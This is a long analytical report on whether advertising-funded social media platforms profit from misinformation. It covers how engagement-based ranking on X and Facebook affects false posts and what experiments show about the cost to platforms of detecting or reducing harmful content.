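# Why social media platforms may tolerate misinformation, and who should pay to detect it

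## How platforms make money and what detecting misinformation involves

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X let people publish posts and videos to large audiences, usually without charging anyone to read or post. Most of the money comes from advertisers. Critics argue that this gives platforms a reason to tolerate false content, because advertisers are buying attention and a false post can hold a reader's attention as well as a true one, or better. Others reply that falsehoods drive away users and advertisers, so even a platform that cares only about profit will want to remove them. Software can find some false posts, but somebody has to pay for it and for the people who check its output, and if a platform earns money from those posts, it may be unwilling to fund that work voluntarily.

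### From attention to revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, is a convenient example because nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 97.6%. The share was almost the same in the first quarter, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

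What Meta sells is impressions. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user, and Meta counts it as delivered when the advertisement appears in front of that user. Some advertisers pay by the impression and others only when a user does something, such as click. Either way the industry usually compares prices per thousand impressions. An auction sets the price, so it rises when more advertisers bid for the same audience. The arithmetic is short:

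impressions = minutes users spend × advertisements shown per minute

advertising revenue = (impressions ÷ 1,000) × price per thousand

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, similarly said that revenue depends on engagement (measured user activity, such as time spent, clicks and shares) and on how well the company turns it into money. Impressions had grown by 14% in a year and the average price per advertisement by 12%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 28%, close to the 27% Meta reported. Li attributed the growth in impressions to more users, more engagement and adjustments to how many advertisements people see.

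Suppose a post keeps a million American users on Facebook for one minute longer than they would otherwise have stayed, and the feed shows one advertisement a minute. That makes a million extra impressions. The e-commerce company Shopify puts the 2026 price of Facebook advertising to American audiences at $18.20 per thousand impressions, so the extra minute would bring in $18,200. Stackmatix's *Facebook Ads Cost Per Impression* (2026) gives an American average of $22.20 for 2025 and a global median of about $11.62. At those prices, the extra minute would bring in $22,200 or about $11,620, respectively.

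These sums are small for Meta, which takes in about $685 million from advertising on an average day. No single post matters to its accounts, but a rule for ordering the feed could if it led every user to spend a little more time on the platform each day.

The example also assumes that users stayed longer than they otherwise would have. If they would have spent the same minute on a cooking video, the post earned the platform nothing extra, no matter how false it was or how many people saw it. Much of the disagreement about whether platforms profit from misinformation is about whether it adds to the time users spend there. Ad prices also vary. Meta told investors that growth in impressions, particularly in products and regions that earn less, had held back its average price. PPC Land reports that the United States and Canada brought in $26.34 billion of Meta's second-quarter advertising revenue,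 about 44% of the total, so a minute of an American's attention is worth far more to the company than a minute in most other countries.

Misinformation that increases the time people spend on a platform now can reduce it later. In its filing, Meta warns investors that people may use its products less if they stop finding them reliable and trustworthy. It adds that bad publicity, including about its handling of misinformation, can reduce engagement and advertisers' demand, and that it has experienced such effects "to varying degrees". In this part of a filing, companies list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the passage is good evidence that these effects exist but not that they are large.

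### Three kinds of false content

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive or to make money. Many writers use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, but that usage is hard to apply because readers can seldom tell from a post whether its author means to deceive. For example, a man who sells a herbal tea might post a video claiming that it cures cancer, knowing that this is false, and a woman who believes the claim might share the same video.

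Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, produced by a group of fact-checking organisations and university researchers, labels everything false or misleading "mis/disinformation", on the grounds that nobody can establish intent from isolated posts. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (Kazemi and Mihalcea, 2023) also defines misinformation without regard to intent. The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of commitments that platforms can sign, covers only verifiably false or misleading information that somebody spreads to deceive or for gain and that may harm the public.

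The choice of definition changes the numbers a lot. Science Feedback and its partners collected posts from October 2025 on five contested topics, among them health, migration and the war in Ukraine, in four European countries. They drew a sample in which widely viewed posts had a higher chance of selection, and had professional fact-checkers judge each one. On TikTok about 25% of the sample was mis/disinformation. Adding abusive posts, and "borderline" posts that support a false story without stating an outright falsehood, brought the figure to about 43%. (Both percentages describe views of posts on those five topics. Neither is a share of everything on TikTok, most of which is presumably about something else.)

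A scam advertisement is a paid advertisement meant to defraud. The fraudster pays the platform directly to show it, whereas a false post earns the platform money only through the advertisements around it. Removing a scam advertisement therefore means giving up a sale, but the platform usually loses less than the full price because the next-highest bidder in the auction can take the slot.

This is why evidence about one kind of content does not automatically apply to another. Meta states in its filing that stricter enforcement against advertisements and advertisers that break its rules reduces its revenue, perhaps by a material amount. But we can't infer from this how much Meta would lose by showing fewer false posts from ordinary users, who pay it nothing. Research on toxic content, meaning rude or hostile posts, also doesn't automatically apply to misinformation, because rude posts can be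 true and polite ones false. Someone arguing from toxicity to misinformation has to assume, for instance, that whatever draws people to quarrels also draws them to falsehoods, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

### How detection works, step by step

Automated detection begins with software that scores a post, an account or an advertisement. The score, often between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the item is to be false or to break a rule. Instagram now does much of the groundwork whether or not it is looking for misinformation. Meta told investors in July 2026 that a large language model processes every public post in Reels (short videos) and Feed, and analyses it on dimensions from topic to tone. The results can go both to the systems that rank posts and to those that enforce content rules. However, detecting that a video is about cancer and sounds excited does not show that its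 claim is false. For that, the software or a person has to compare the claim with evidence from outside the video.

End-to-end encryption on services such as WhatsApp keeps the company from seeing what users send each other, so it has no messages to score. Kazemi and Mihalcea point to one way around this, a "tipline" to which users forward doubtful claims for checking.

To act on a score, a platform has to pick a threshold, the value at which it acts. In a field experiment that one of the researchers describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, volunteers used a browser extension that scored the text of posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube for toxicity and hid anything at 0.2 or above. A score of 0.2 meant the algorithm predicted that two people in ten would call the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This threshold was strict, because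 the extension could hide a post that eight readers in ten might have seen nothing wrong with. A threshold of 0.9 would have hidden far less and left more hostility in view. The content of a post doesn't determine the right threshold, so whoever picks it has to trade off missed cases against false positives, which are legitimate items wrongly flagged.

Majority opinion is also a less reliable test for misinformation than for rudeness. If eight people in ten find a comment rude, it is rude in about the only sense that matters, but eight in ten can be wrong about whether a treatment cures cancer.

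A platform can also use several thresholds. With invented numbers, it might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If the tea video scored 0.7, it would go to a reviewer, who can look up the medical evidence and notice whether a video is a parody. But people are slower than software, and the video may keep collecting views while it waits for review.

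The platform then decides whether to act. It can remove the video, which ends its impressions on that platform, or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. It can also leave the video up and add a label with a warning or a correction. Some labels concern a post's origin and not its truth; Science Feedback found that only 16.5% of the AI-generated mis/disinformation in its samples was visibly marked as synthetic. If the platform shares advertising revenue with its users, it can stop paying the person who posted the video, which removes a motive for making another but leaves the first one up. Or it can do nothing, because the score fell short, no rule forbids the claim, or acting would cost too much. A false post that stays up therefore doesn't prove that detection failed, since the software may have flagged it correctly and the company may have chosen not to act.

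### Harm that falls on someone else

Suppose a woman with an early, treatable tumour sees the tea video and puts off surgery for six months. She may lose her best chance of recovery, and her hospital and its funders later pay for harder treatment. The platform earned less than four cents from the perhaps two advertisements it showed her around the video, and it pays nothing towards her treatment.

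Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Kazemi and Mihalcea compare misinformation to pollution for this reason, and list delayed treatment and wasted health spending among its effects. If ten cents' worth of detection would have spared the woman and her hospital $50,000, the ten cents were worth spending. But a company that considers only its own losses may reasonably decline to spend them, even if it wishes no one ill.

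Nobody knows how large the total harm is. Kazemi and Mihalcea say there are no good public estimates, and the ones they quote support this. A 2019 report put the worldwide damage from fake news at $78 billion a year, including $17 billion from financial misinformation in the United States. But a 2017 study gave the same $17 billion figure for what American retirement savers lose by following financial advisers with conflicts of interest, which has little to do with social media. Nobody could work out a platform's share of the damage from totals like these.

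The platform does bear some of the harm if the woman learns that the video misled her and stops trusting what she sees there. Detection also has externalities. If the same software hides a post in which an oncologist correctly warns that the tea interferes with chemotherapy, the doctor loses an audience, patients lose good advice, and the platform again loses a few cents. So a platform left to itself may detect too little misinformation, while one that faces heavy penalties for missing falsehoods and none for suppressing truths may well remove too much.

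### Paying, building, running and deciding

Responsibility for detecting misinformation can mean any of four jobs: paying for detection, building the software and procedures, running them day to day, and deciding what counts as false. One company can do all four, but they can also be divided.

The European measurement shows that different organizations can fund detection, run it and judge the posts. The European Media and Information Fund financed the project. Science Feedback and its partners designed the method and ran it, using a model from OpenAI to filter out irrelevant posts, and professional fact-checkers decided which posts were false. No platform designed the study, ran it or judged the posts. But the platforms held the data. The group asked six of them for a random sample of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave a more laborious form of access, and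 for the other three the researchers used search functions and third-party tools. An outsider needs the platform's cooperation, or a law that compels it, both to run detection and to have the posts it finds removed or demoted.

Keeping the jobs separate helps because most objections apply to only one or two of them. The fear of state censorship is about governments deciding what is false, so it applies much less to a government that only collects money and passes it to someone independent. The suspicion that platforms will be lenient toward profitable falsehoods is a reason to worry about who runs detection and sets the threshold, but not a reason to excuse platforms from paying.

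Defining misinformation, detecting it and paying for detection can never be completely separated. Kazemi and Mihalcea propose taxing platforms according to how much misinformation they carry and letting them choose how to reduce it, which they see as a way to avoid government regulation of speech. They deliberately leave the definition of misinformation to democratic deliberation. But calculating the tax requires counting false posts, so whoever counts them must decide which posts are false. Engineers also decide many cases in advance when they choose the examples used to train a detection model, and a funder who dislikes the results can stop paying.

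## How ranking for engagement rewards false and sensational posts

A platform such as X has far more posts available than a user will read, so it has to order them. The simplest order is chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts the user follows at the top. Most large platforms default instead to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will react to them. If people react more to false posts than to accurate ones, the false posts rank higher, even if nobody at the company favours them. But people also choose whom to follow and what to click, and some would see the same falsehoods in any order.

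### From predicted reactions to a score

X published much of its ranking code in March 2023, which makes its system the easiest to describe. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the main parts of it. For each visit, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows, and a simple model narrows the pool. A neural network then estimates the probability that this user will like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The last step turns those estimates into a single number:

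score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over likes, reshares, comments and other reactions

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The probabilities are forecasts, which the company can check against what users later do. The company chooses the weights based on what it wants more of. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

Facebook made a similar choice in 2018, when it reorganised its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz list the points Facebook gave each type of interaction in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether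 the two people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Take two invented posts, one accurate and one false. Users are more likely to like the accurate post, but more likely to reshare the false one or argue underneath it. Ignoring the adjustments, and treating every reshare as one without text, the scores are:

| | Like (weight 1) | Reshare (weight 5) | Comment (weight 30) | Score |
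|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate post | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 | 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 | 0.135 |
| False post | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.01 × 30 = 0.30 | 0.38 |

The false post scores almost three times as high as the accurate one, and most of its score comes from comments. If detection software flagged it and the platform halved its score, it would still rank above the accurate post, at 0.19 against 0.135. The platform would have to cut the score by about 65% to reverse the order. It could also reverse the order without detecting anything, by changing the weights. If every reaction counted 1, the accurate post would score 0.057 and the false one 0.05.

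The result depends on the assumption that the false post draws five times as many comments. With other probabilities, the same weights would favour the accurate post.

### Which reactions false posts attract

On X, the assumption that ranking for engagement favours false posts seems to be wrong, at least for American election news. Li and Gao analysed 40 million posts from May to November 2024. They classed posts as low-credibility if they linked to websites on a published list of unreliable sources, and high-credibility if they linked to mainstream outlets. Only 2.2% of posts fell into either group. Among posts with the same total engagement, low-credibility ones averaged 3.7 reposts and 1.6 replies, against 3.2 reposts and 2.1 replies for high-credibility ones. X gives replies by far the largest weight, so the low-credibility posts scored lower on average in the rebuilt ranking system,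 at 3.94 against 4.42.

Li and Gao still blame the formula, because it adds up the predictions, so enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a shortage of predicted replies. They regard replies and quote-posts as thoughtful, and likes and reposts as instant reactions, so they propose a gate that shrinks a post's score unless the software predicts enough replies and quotes. In their simulations, the gate cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by between 3% and 8%, depending on how strict it was, and raised the expected engagement per showing. Changing the weights was less promising, since about three-quarters of the 2,083 sets they tried moved exposure towards low-credibility posts, as did halving only the weight on replies. X cut that weight to 5 in August 2026 and gave quote-posts the same weight, which made no clear difference in the simulation.

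These effects are modest, and the simulation doesn't account for people changing their behavior. If X adopted the gate, people who post falsehoods to build an audience could start ending them with a provocative question. Even without the gate, the low-credibility posts each got about a third as many impressions on average as a high-credibility post, presumably in part because mainstream outlets have more followers. Li and Gao argue only that such posts get more exposure than they would under a stricter formula, not that the current formula ranks them above accurate ones.

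### Reshares on Facebook

Facebook discovered that replies aren't always thoughtful. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Hagey and Horwitz also describe a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Both examples are about publishers and politicians working out which posts the formula favoured and producing more of them, though neither is about misinformation.

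Facebook had mixed reasons for the change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that people would be better off interacting with friends than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Inside the company, staff also worried that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017 and that users might eventually leave. By August 2018 the company's tests suggested that the change had worked commercially. People spent less time on the site, and presumably Facebook lost some impressions, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Engagement therefore covers several measures that can move in different directions, and a post that provokes comments may not keep people on the site for longer.

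Facebook's researchers on misinformation concentrated on reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", they wrote in internal memos. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Others identified a part of the score called "downstream MSI", which raised a post if the software predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it. Early tests indicated that weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When the team asked to extend it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented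 the proposal.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post about countries at risk of violence, describes a plan for a broader trial of three changes, to run for a month on a small share of users. One slowed down posts that were being reshared in quick succession, another demoted posts two or more reshares away from the original, and the last dropped the downstream prediction for all content. Staff liked these changes because they don't require a judgement about any individual post. In many of those countries, Facebook had gaps in its fact-checking and its classifiers missed a good deal, but slowing fast-moving posts works in any language. A platform that finds detection too expensive could use these changes instead, though they would also slow true posts, including urgent ones. The post describes the effects on misinformation as proven but gives no figures, and a colleague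 commented that the data linking long reshare chains to misinformation came only from the United States.

Academics later found something similar in experiments run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. In one experiment, they removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Klepper (2023) reports in *'It's not simple'* that these users saw significantly less news from untrustworthy sources. They also saw less political news of every kind, and their political attitudes didn't change. This is stronger evidence than the internal memos because the researchers tested the effect of changing the feed, whereas the pattern in the memos could have reflected only certain users' taste for resharing falsehoods.

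The account above describes Facebook's feed in the past, and the 2018 weights may no longer apply. In 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

### How much misinformation people see

If ranking favours falsehoods, the accounts that post them should get more reactions than expected from their follower counts. Science Feedback and its partners tested this in their study of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Using about 100 search terms in each language, they collected 3.3 million posts from October 2025, with about 18 billion views in total. From these they drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, making a post with a million views 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then classified the posts and set aside irrelevant ones, such as sport and celebrity gossip. Prevalence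 is the number of false or misleading posts divided by the total number of false or misleading, credible, and unverifiable (mostly opinion) posts.

| Platform | Prevalence (95% confidence interval) | "Misinformation premium" |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | about 2 |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | about 9 |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | about 11 |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | about 10 |
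| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | about 4 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | no significant difference |

Since the group's first measurement in spring 2025, prevalence had risen on TikTok (from about 20%) and YouTube (from about 8.5%) and stayed broadly stable elsewhere.

Half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The percentages cover only posts on the five contested topics, not whole feeds. If one in twenty posts in a Facebook feed were about these topics, a prevalence of 15% would be 0.75% of the feed.

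The "misinformation premium" is the ratio of engagement with unreliable accounts to engagement with credible ones, measured in likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers. The group classed accounts as unreliable if they had shared at least two false or misleading posts, and as credible if they shared almost nothing but credible information. On X, the unreliable accounts averaged 11.9 and the credible ones 1.26. A significant premium remained when the group compared accounts with similar numbers of followers. They checked this because small accounts tend to get more reactions per follower, and the credible accounts on X had about nine times as many followers as the unreliable ones.

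This is still a correlation. The ranking may have promoted these posts, or the followers of such accounts may be more inclined to react, and not necessarily to falsehood. The group also tracked accounts that fitted neither category, many of which mainly post opinion. On X, these uncategorised accounts got 18.1 reactions per post per 1,000 followers, well above the unreliable accounts, and they also came out ahead on TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. News organisations and scientific institutions may therefore be less engaging than other accounts in general. On Facebook and YouTube, however, the unreliable accounts also beat the uncategorised accounts, by 4.8 to 1.4 and 8 to 3 respectively, so falsehoods, or something that goes with them, seem to attract reactions on those two platforms.

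Many researchers think that most people see little misinformation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite five studies for this view, including a 2024 Nature article by Budak and colleagues, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. A much larger study has since supported it. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, used data on every active American adult on the two platforms. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, gives the main figures. Sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods made up 1.1% of the median user's feed on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. However, nearly 80% of this material on Facebook went to 23% of accounts (53 million), which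 each received, on average, about 13 times as much as each remaining account.

The 1.1% and the 15% are compatible because they are shares of different things. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured content from unreliable sources as a share of everything in American feeds in 2020, while Science Feedback measured false posts as a share of posts on contested topics in Europe five years later. Counting by source also misses falsehoods from ordinary users and includes accurate posts from unreliable sources. The concentration probably matters more than the average for a platform's incentives, because the company's gain or loss from removing this material depends mostly on how a quarter of its users respond.

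### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They gave a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election. On both platforms, these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. If ranking for engagement promotes misinformation, the chronological feed should have reduced the amount they saw.

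Participants with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platform. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a research centre at New York University, reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group, and Klepper adds that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. In this experiment, the ranked feed was better for Meta's business and also carried less untrustworthy content, which is evidence that profit and limiting such content don't always conflict.

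Facebook's ranking in those months was unusual, though. In the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported that Zuckerberg agreed to an emergency change in the days after the election, when false stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were spreading widely. Facebook had a secret "news ecosystem quality" score for each news publisher, based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally played a minor part in ranking, and Zuckerberg let staff increase its weight. Large outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so. Facebook had prepared this and other "break glass" measures in case of a contested election. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said there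 had never been a plan to make the measures permanent.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook made 63 break-glass changes during the experiment and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that most people did not normally see. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat only partly answers the objection, because it concerns other systems Facebook might have used, not changes to the standard system midway through the experiment.

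Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues, using a separate set of Meta data on news links, estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% during the period of the emergency measures. If the measures caused that entire fall and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed's untrustworthy share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower.

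This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency measures covered only part of the experiment. On the other hand, a surge of false election stories may have hidden some of the measures' effect. The calculation suggests that the measures could account for about half of the difference. Even without them, Facebook's ordinary ranking would probably have shown people less from untrustworthy sources than a purely chronological feed. The likely reason is that it never relied on predicted reactions alone. It already gave some weight to publisher quality, and Facebook could increase that weight within days.

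Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a second test, on X, without the company's involvement. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they paid American users in the summer of 2023 to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and those from entertainment accounts about 21% more often.

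The experiment didn't measure whether the posts were true. A feed with fewer news organisations and more activists may well contain more falsehoods, but either group can be right or wrong. Companies can also rank news organisations very differently. X's system pushed them down in 2023, whereas Facebook had deliberately pushed the reputable ones up in November 2020.

Platforms could also replace engagement ranking with something other than chronological order. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five new rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both American parties or challenge stereotypes about them, and the last added stories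 from 95 credible news outlets. Averaged over all five, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but on X it rose by 0.32. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell very slightly.

None of the five rankings demoted posts for being false, so the results provide little direct evidence about misinformation. Even the ranking that added credible news didn't measurably improve what people knew about current affairs. But outsiders with a browser extension increased the time people spent on X, so X's own ranking can't have been the one that held their attention best. This matters for the argument about incentives because it means a company won't always lose by ranking posts differently.

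### What ranking causes and what users choose

David Lazer, a political scientist who worked on the 2020 experiments and is quoted by Klepper, says the algorithms help people follow their own inclinations. Evidence from the chronological feed supports this view. Even without ranking, the feed contained plenty of untrustworthy content because users' friends or the pages they followed posted it. Users would therefore still see some misinformation if platforms stopped ranking posts, and on Facebook in 2020 they would probably have seen more of it.

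However, people choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has already shown them. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched to X's ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the seven weeks, the researchers looked at what these people would have seen in chronological order. It included 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Going the other way had no such effect, since users who turned the ranking off kept the accounts they had already followed. (People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from everyone else in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.)

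The chronological feed in the Facebook experiment still drew on lists of friends and pages that users had built up over years of ranked feeds. Ranking may have first introduced them to some of the untrustworthy sources in that feed. Nobody has tested this for misinformation, and X's effect on political follows may not carry over. If it does, switching off ranking for three months would understate its long-run effect.

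Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to separate the two causes with a model. One part determines which posts a user sees, and the other determines whether she reposts them. They fitted the model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and simulated several changes. A chronological feed spread users' attention over more politicians and news outlets and made the audiences of different camps overlap more. Prompting users to think about accuracy slightly narrowed their attention and barely changed the separation between camps. Both changes reduced engagement a little. On these measures, changing what people see did more than changing how they respond to it. However, neither measure tracks whether posts are true, and the model assumes that nobody reposts an account they hadn't reposted the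 month before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which Gauthier and colleagues found to be so persistent.

The evidence most clearly shows that platforms can control how much misinformation reaches users. Removing reshares reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, and giving more weight to publisher quality probably did too. Users' choices explain a good deal about who sees misinformation, but in another of the 2020 experiments, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut what users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both Facebook and Instagram, even though those users hadn't changed whom they followed or what they liked. The cut had no measurable effect on their attitudes over the following months, which is a reason to doubt some of the larger claims about harm.

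## What happens to use and revenue when harmful content is reduced

Platforms can control how much misinformation reaches users, but reducing it may cost them money. Users may leave sooner once the false posts are gone and so see fewer advertisements, or they may find the feed better and return more often, which could cover the cost of the clean-up. The most detailed public test removed rude and hostile posts, not false ones. Facebook has run tests closer to misinformation, but outsiders know about them mostly from leaks and have few figures.

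### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports the browser-extension experiment used earlier as an example of a threshold. The researchers recruited 742 desktop users in July 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter (now X), and recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random. This draft of the paper gives the threshold as 0.3, while the ProMarket article gives 0.2. When the extension hid a post, the posts below it moved up to fill the gap. Participants knew only that the extension might change what was on the page.

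The average toxicity of what they saw fell by 73%. Their use of the platforms changed as follows:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Time spent | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Advertisement impressions | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | not measured |

On Facebook, participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day. Ad impressions probably fell by more than time did, because Facebook places ads between posts in the feed and participants got through about 25% fewer posts. That count includes anything the extension hid, so the hiding itself can't explain the drop. At 2022 prices, the researchers estimated that the two companies lost $440 in revenue across all users over the six weeks, or about 1.4 cents per person per day.

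A platform that hid toxic posts from everyone wouldn't necessarily lose 27% of its revenue. With less ad space for sale, the auction price should rise, but an experiment on a few hundred people is far too small to affect it. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where participants said they spent 56% of their Facebook time.

The estimates are uncertain too. The margin of error on the Facebook figure runs from about 17% to 36%, and when that margin is calculated more cautiously, the fall in overall engagement across the three platforms is only weakly significant. The control group saw an unchanged feed, so some of the effect might come from removing posts that the ranking had picked for that user, whether or not they were toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt this, because another experiment reduced like-minded content on Facebook without reducing time spent. They also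 found that the mix of topics barely changed.

Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 other websites, an increase of 22%, and nearly all of it went to other social media such as Reddit. This extra time equals most of the time the three platforms lost. If every platform had hidden toxic posts, people would have had fewer places to go, and each company might have lost less. A platform may therefore lose more by hiding such posts alone than by doing so under a rule that also binds its competitors.

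Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the same pattern of less time, fewer impressions and a shift to other platforms in the abstract of their May 2026 revision. However, the experiment tested toxicity, not falsehood. The software didn't check whether claims were true, so it would have hidden a rude correction of the herbal tea video and left the video's polite description in place.

### Demoting posts that users call "bad for the world"

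Facebook's own tests covered a broader category, posts that users considered bad for the world. In November 2020, around the time of the "break glass" measures, its engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. Roose and colleagues reviewed a summary. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. The team then trained software to predict these answers and demoted the posts that the software predicted users would call bad.

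The first version showed people less objectionable content, but they opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this number, called "sessions". According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". So the team tried demoting more posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

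Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, replied that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. His reply is compatible with the summary, since a fall in sessions could have been one reason among several. According to the summary, the fall led the team to look for another approach.

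The tests suggest that a platform can demote some harmful content without measurably reducing sessions, but that sessions fall when it demotes more. It is impossible to tell how much more, because Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell or how much content each version demoted. The results also don't isolate misinformation, since users might call a post bad for the world because it is false, because it is cruel, or because it accurately reports a massacre.

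### Blocking false posts on a small platform

One outside experiment did target misinformation itself. Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues (2024), in *The spread of (mis)information*, worked with Baang, a non-profit service in Pakistan that people phone to record spoken posts and hear other people's. For two months in the summer of 2020, they randomly assigned callers, along with anyone those callers had referred, to one of three versions. In the ordinary version, posts appeared immediately, and moderators would remove COVID-19 misinformation if users flagged it. In the second, a moderator reviewed every post before it appeared and blocked false claims about the disease. In the third, moderators also reviewed every post first but let the false ones through with a recorded rebuttal attached.

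The two reviewed versions had 19% fewer daily users, who each spent 26% fewer minutes a day on the service. Total time was 42% lower.

People are more likely to have left mainly because reviewing everything in advance delayed ordinary posts, by 67 minutes on average, than because they missed the misinformation. Among people who posted, use fell mainly after their first post, when they would have noticed that it hadn't appeared. Use also fell in the version that kept the false posts. Only about 8% of the 389 posts that callers recorded about COVID-19 were false, or roughly 30 of more than 13,000 posts overall. The average user of the ordinary version heard less than eight seconds of false posts in two months.

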